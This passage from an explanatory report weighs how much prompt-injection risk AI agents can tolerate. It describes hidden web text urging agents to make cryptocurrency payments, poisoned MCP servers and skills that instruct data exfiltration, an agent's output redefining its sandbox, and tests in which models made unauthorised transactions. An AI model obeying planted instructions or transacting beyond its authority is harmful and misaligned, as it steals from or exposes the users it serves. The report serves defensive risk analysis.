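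Other attackers have tried to get money directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The pages alone don't show that any agent paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. An agent can lose money this way only if its model follows the hidden text and its software lets it pay a stranger. A fixed list of payees would prevent it from paying strangers.

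Attackers also hide instructions in the software that people install for their agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tools, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tools, 0% ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% included instructions for agents to send data out. These are shares of suspicious components, so they do not measure how common malicious components are overall.

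These components are difficult to handle with a defence based on provenance. The user chose to install the skill, so the agent has some reason to follow its instructions, but the user probably never read them. A limit on where the agent may send data would work even if the model missed the problem.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and several describe demonstrations or attempts rather than losses. They show how the attacks work and that attackers have started trying them, but they can't be used to calculate the success rate a company would need to estimate its risk.

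### Whether a low rate is good enough

Many practitioners still judge agents by the worst case. Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). A year later, a post on his blog about Opus 5 called the new chart interesting. This does not contradict his earlier statement, since a model can be the best so far at resisting attacks and still not be secure.

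Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to the software security foundation OWASP, calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem because models lack a firm barrier between instructions and data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported Fogel's view from a London security conference in June. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warns that developers may never fully solve the problem at the model level, according to SuperAlign's paraphrase.

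Fogel wants companies to limit what a hijacked agent can do, but he does not think the usual limits are enough. In some attacks, lists of approved commands helped the attacker because they already included the commands the attack required. In others, the agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. He considers Willison's and Meta's rules about combining powers useful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three powers. He therefore recommends monitoring that keeps up with the agents, short-lived credentials and automatic ways to stop an agent.

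OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It compares an agent to a customer-support employee who can issue refunds and whom fraudsters try to deceive, Blockchain News reports. Because nobody expects the employee to see through every trick, a fixed system caps the refunds and flags suspicious patterns. OpenAI applies the same principle to ChatGPT with a mechanism called Safe Url. If an attacker persuades the agent to send data from a conversation to an outsider, Safe Url detects the attempt and either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action.

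The comparison with fraud offers a different standard. Banks and shops do not prevent every fraud. They keep the losses below what the business can bear. If a company faces *n* attacks a year, a share *s* of them succeeds and each success costs *L* on average, its expected yearly loss is

$$n \times s \times L.$$

Suppose a company receives 10,000 hostile invoices a year, its assistant falls for 0.2% of them, and each theft costs €5,000. The company loses €100,000 a year. Capping unreviewed payments at €500 would reduce this to at most €10,000 without changing the model. On this view, a developer who lowers *s* and an engineer who limits *L* both reduce the loss, and neither has to be perfect.

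People who insist on the worst case sometimes overstate risk by treating the share of attacks that succeed as the share of uses that go wrong. Check Point's index, which Merveille described to Clubic, tested 128 models with about 3,000 malicious requests each, including attempts to break a model's rules and to extract data. The requests succeeded 8.3% of the time against the best model, Grok 4.7, and 62% of the time against the worst. Merveille asked whether anyone would get into a car that had an 8% chance of hitting a tree. That comparison treats every use of a model as an attack. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, about one document in 125,000 will hijack an agent that gives way to 8% of attacks.

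That calculation treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers send more when attacks are profitable. Suppose a hostile email costs a thief one cent to send. If 20% of his emails work, each theft costs him five cents on average. If a hundredfold improvement in the model cuts that rate to 0.2%, each theft costs him €5, which is still cheap for anyone who expects to steal €5,000. Card fraud can also be profitable at a low success rate, but banks can reverse many payments, cancel cards and trace accounts.

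Accepting some rate of successful attacks is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is limited and reversible. In case A, the stolen inbox, the loss may be impossible to limit or reverse once the thief has read the emails. A developer there has good reason to demand a guarantee, and isolation can provide one by giving the assistant no way to send the inbox out. The comparison with fraud is also weaker because the same trick may work on every copy of a model in the same month, whereas different clerks fall for different tricks.

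Agents also do harm without an attacker, so perfect resistance to injection would not eliminate the risk. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With no instructions about when to ask the user first, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the tests designed to provoke them, and Astra did so in 6.8%. With a policy on asking for confirmation, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. These tests were deliberately difficult, but they suggest that companies need payment limits even if they don't expect an attack.

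A defense can also keep the attack rate low but leave the agent unable to finish most of its users' tasks. Help Net Security points out that in the study by He and colleagues, a small agent protected by PromptGuard resisted one attack slightly better than the agent trained with PIPETTE but finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

For case B, the false account number, companies have long had a benchmark, since human clerks also pay forged invoices and firms already budget for the losses. An assistant that makes this mistake less often than the clerk it replaces would meet the fraud standard, at least at first. But a thief can buy access to the same assistant and test invoices on it until one gets through, which he can seldom do with a particular clerk. The comparison is fair only if the assistant's testers have had the same chance to practise as a thief would.
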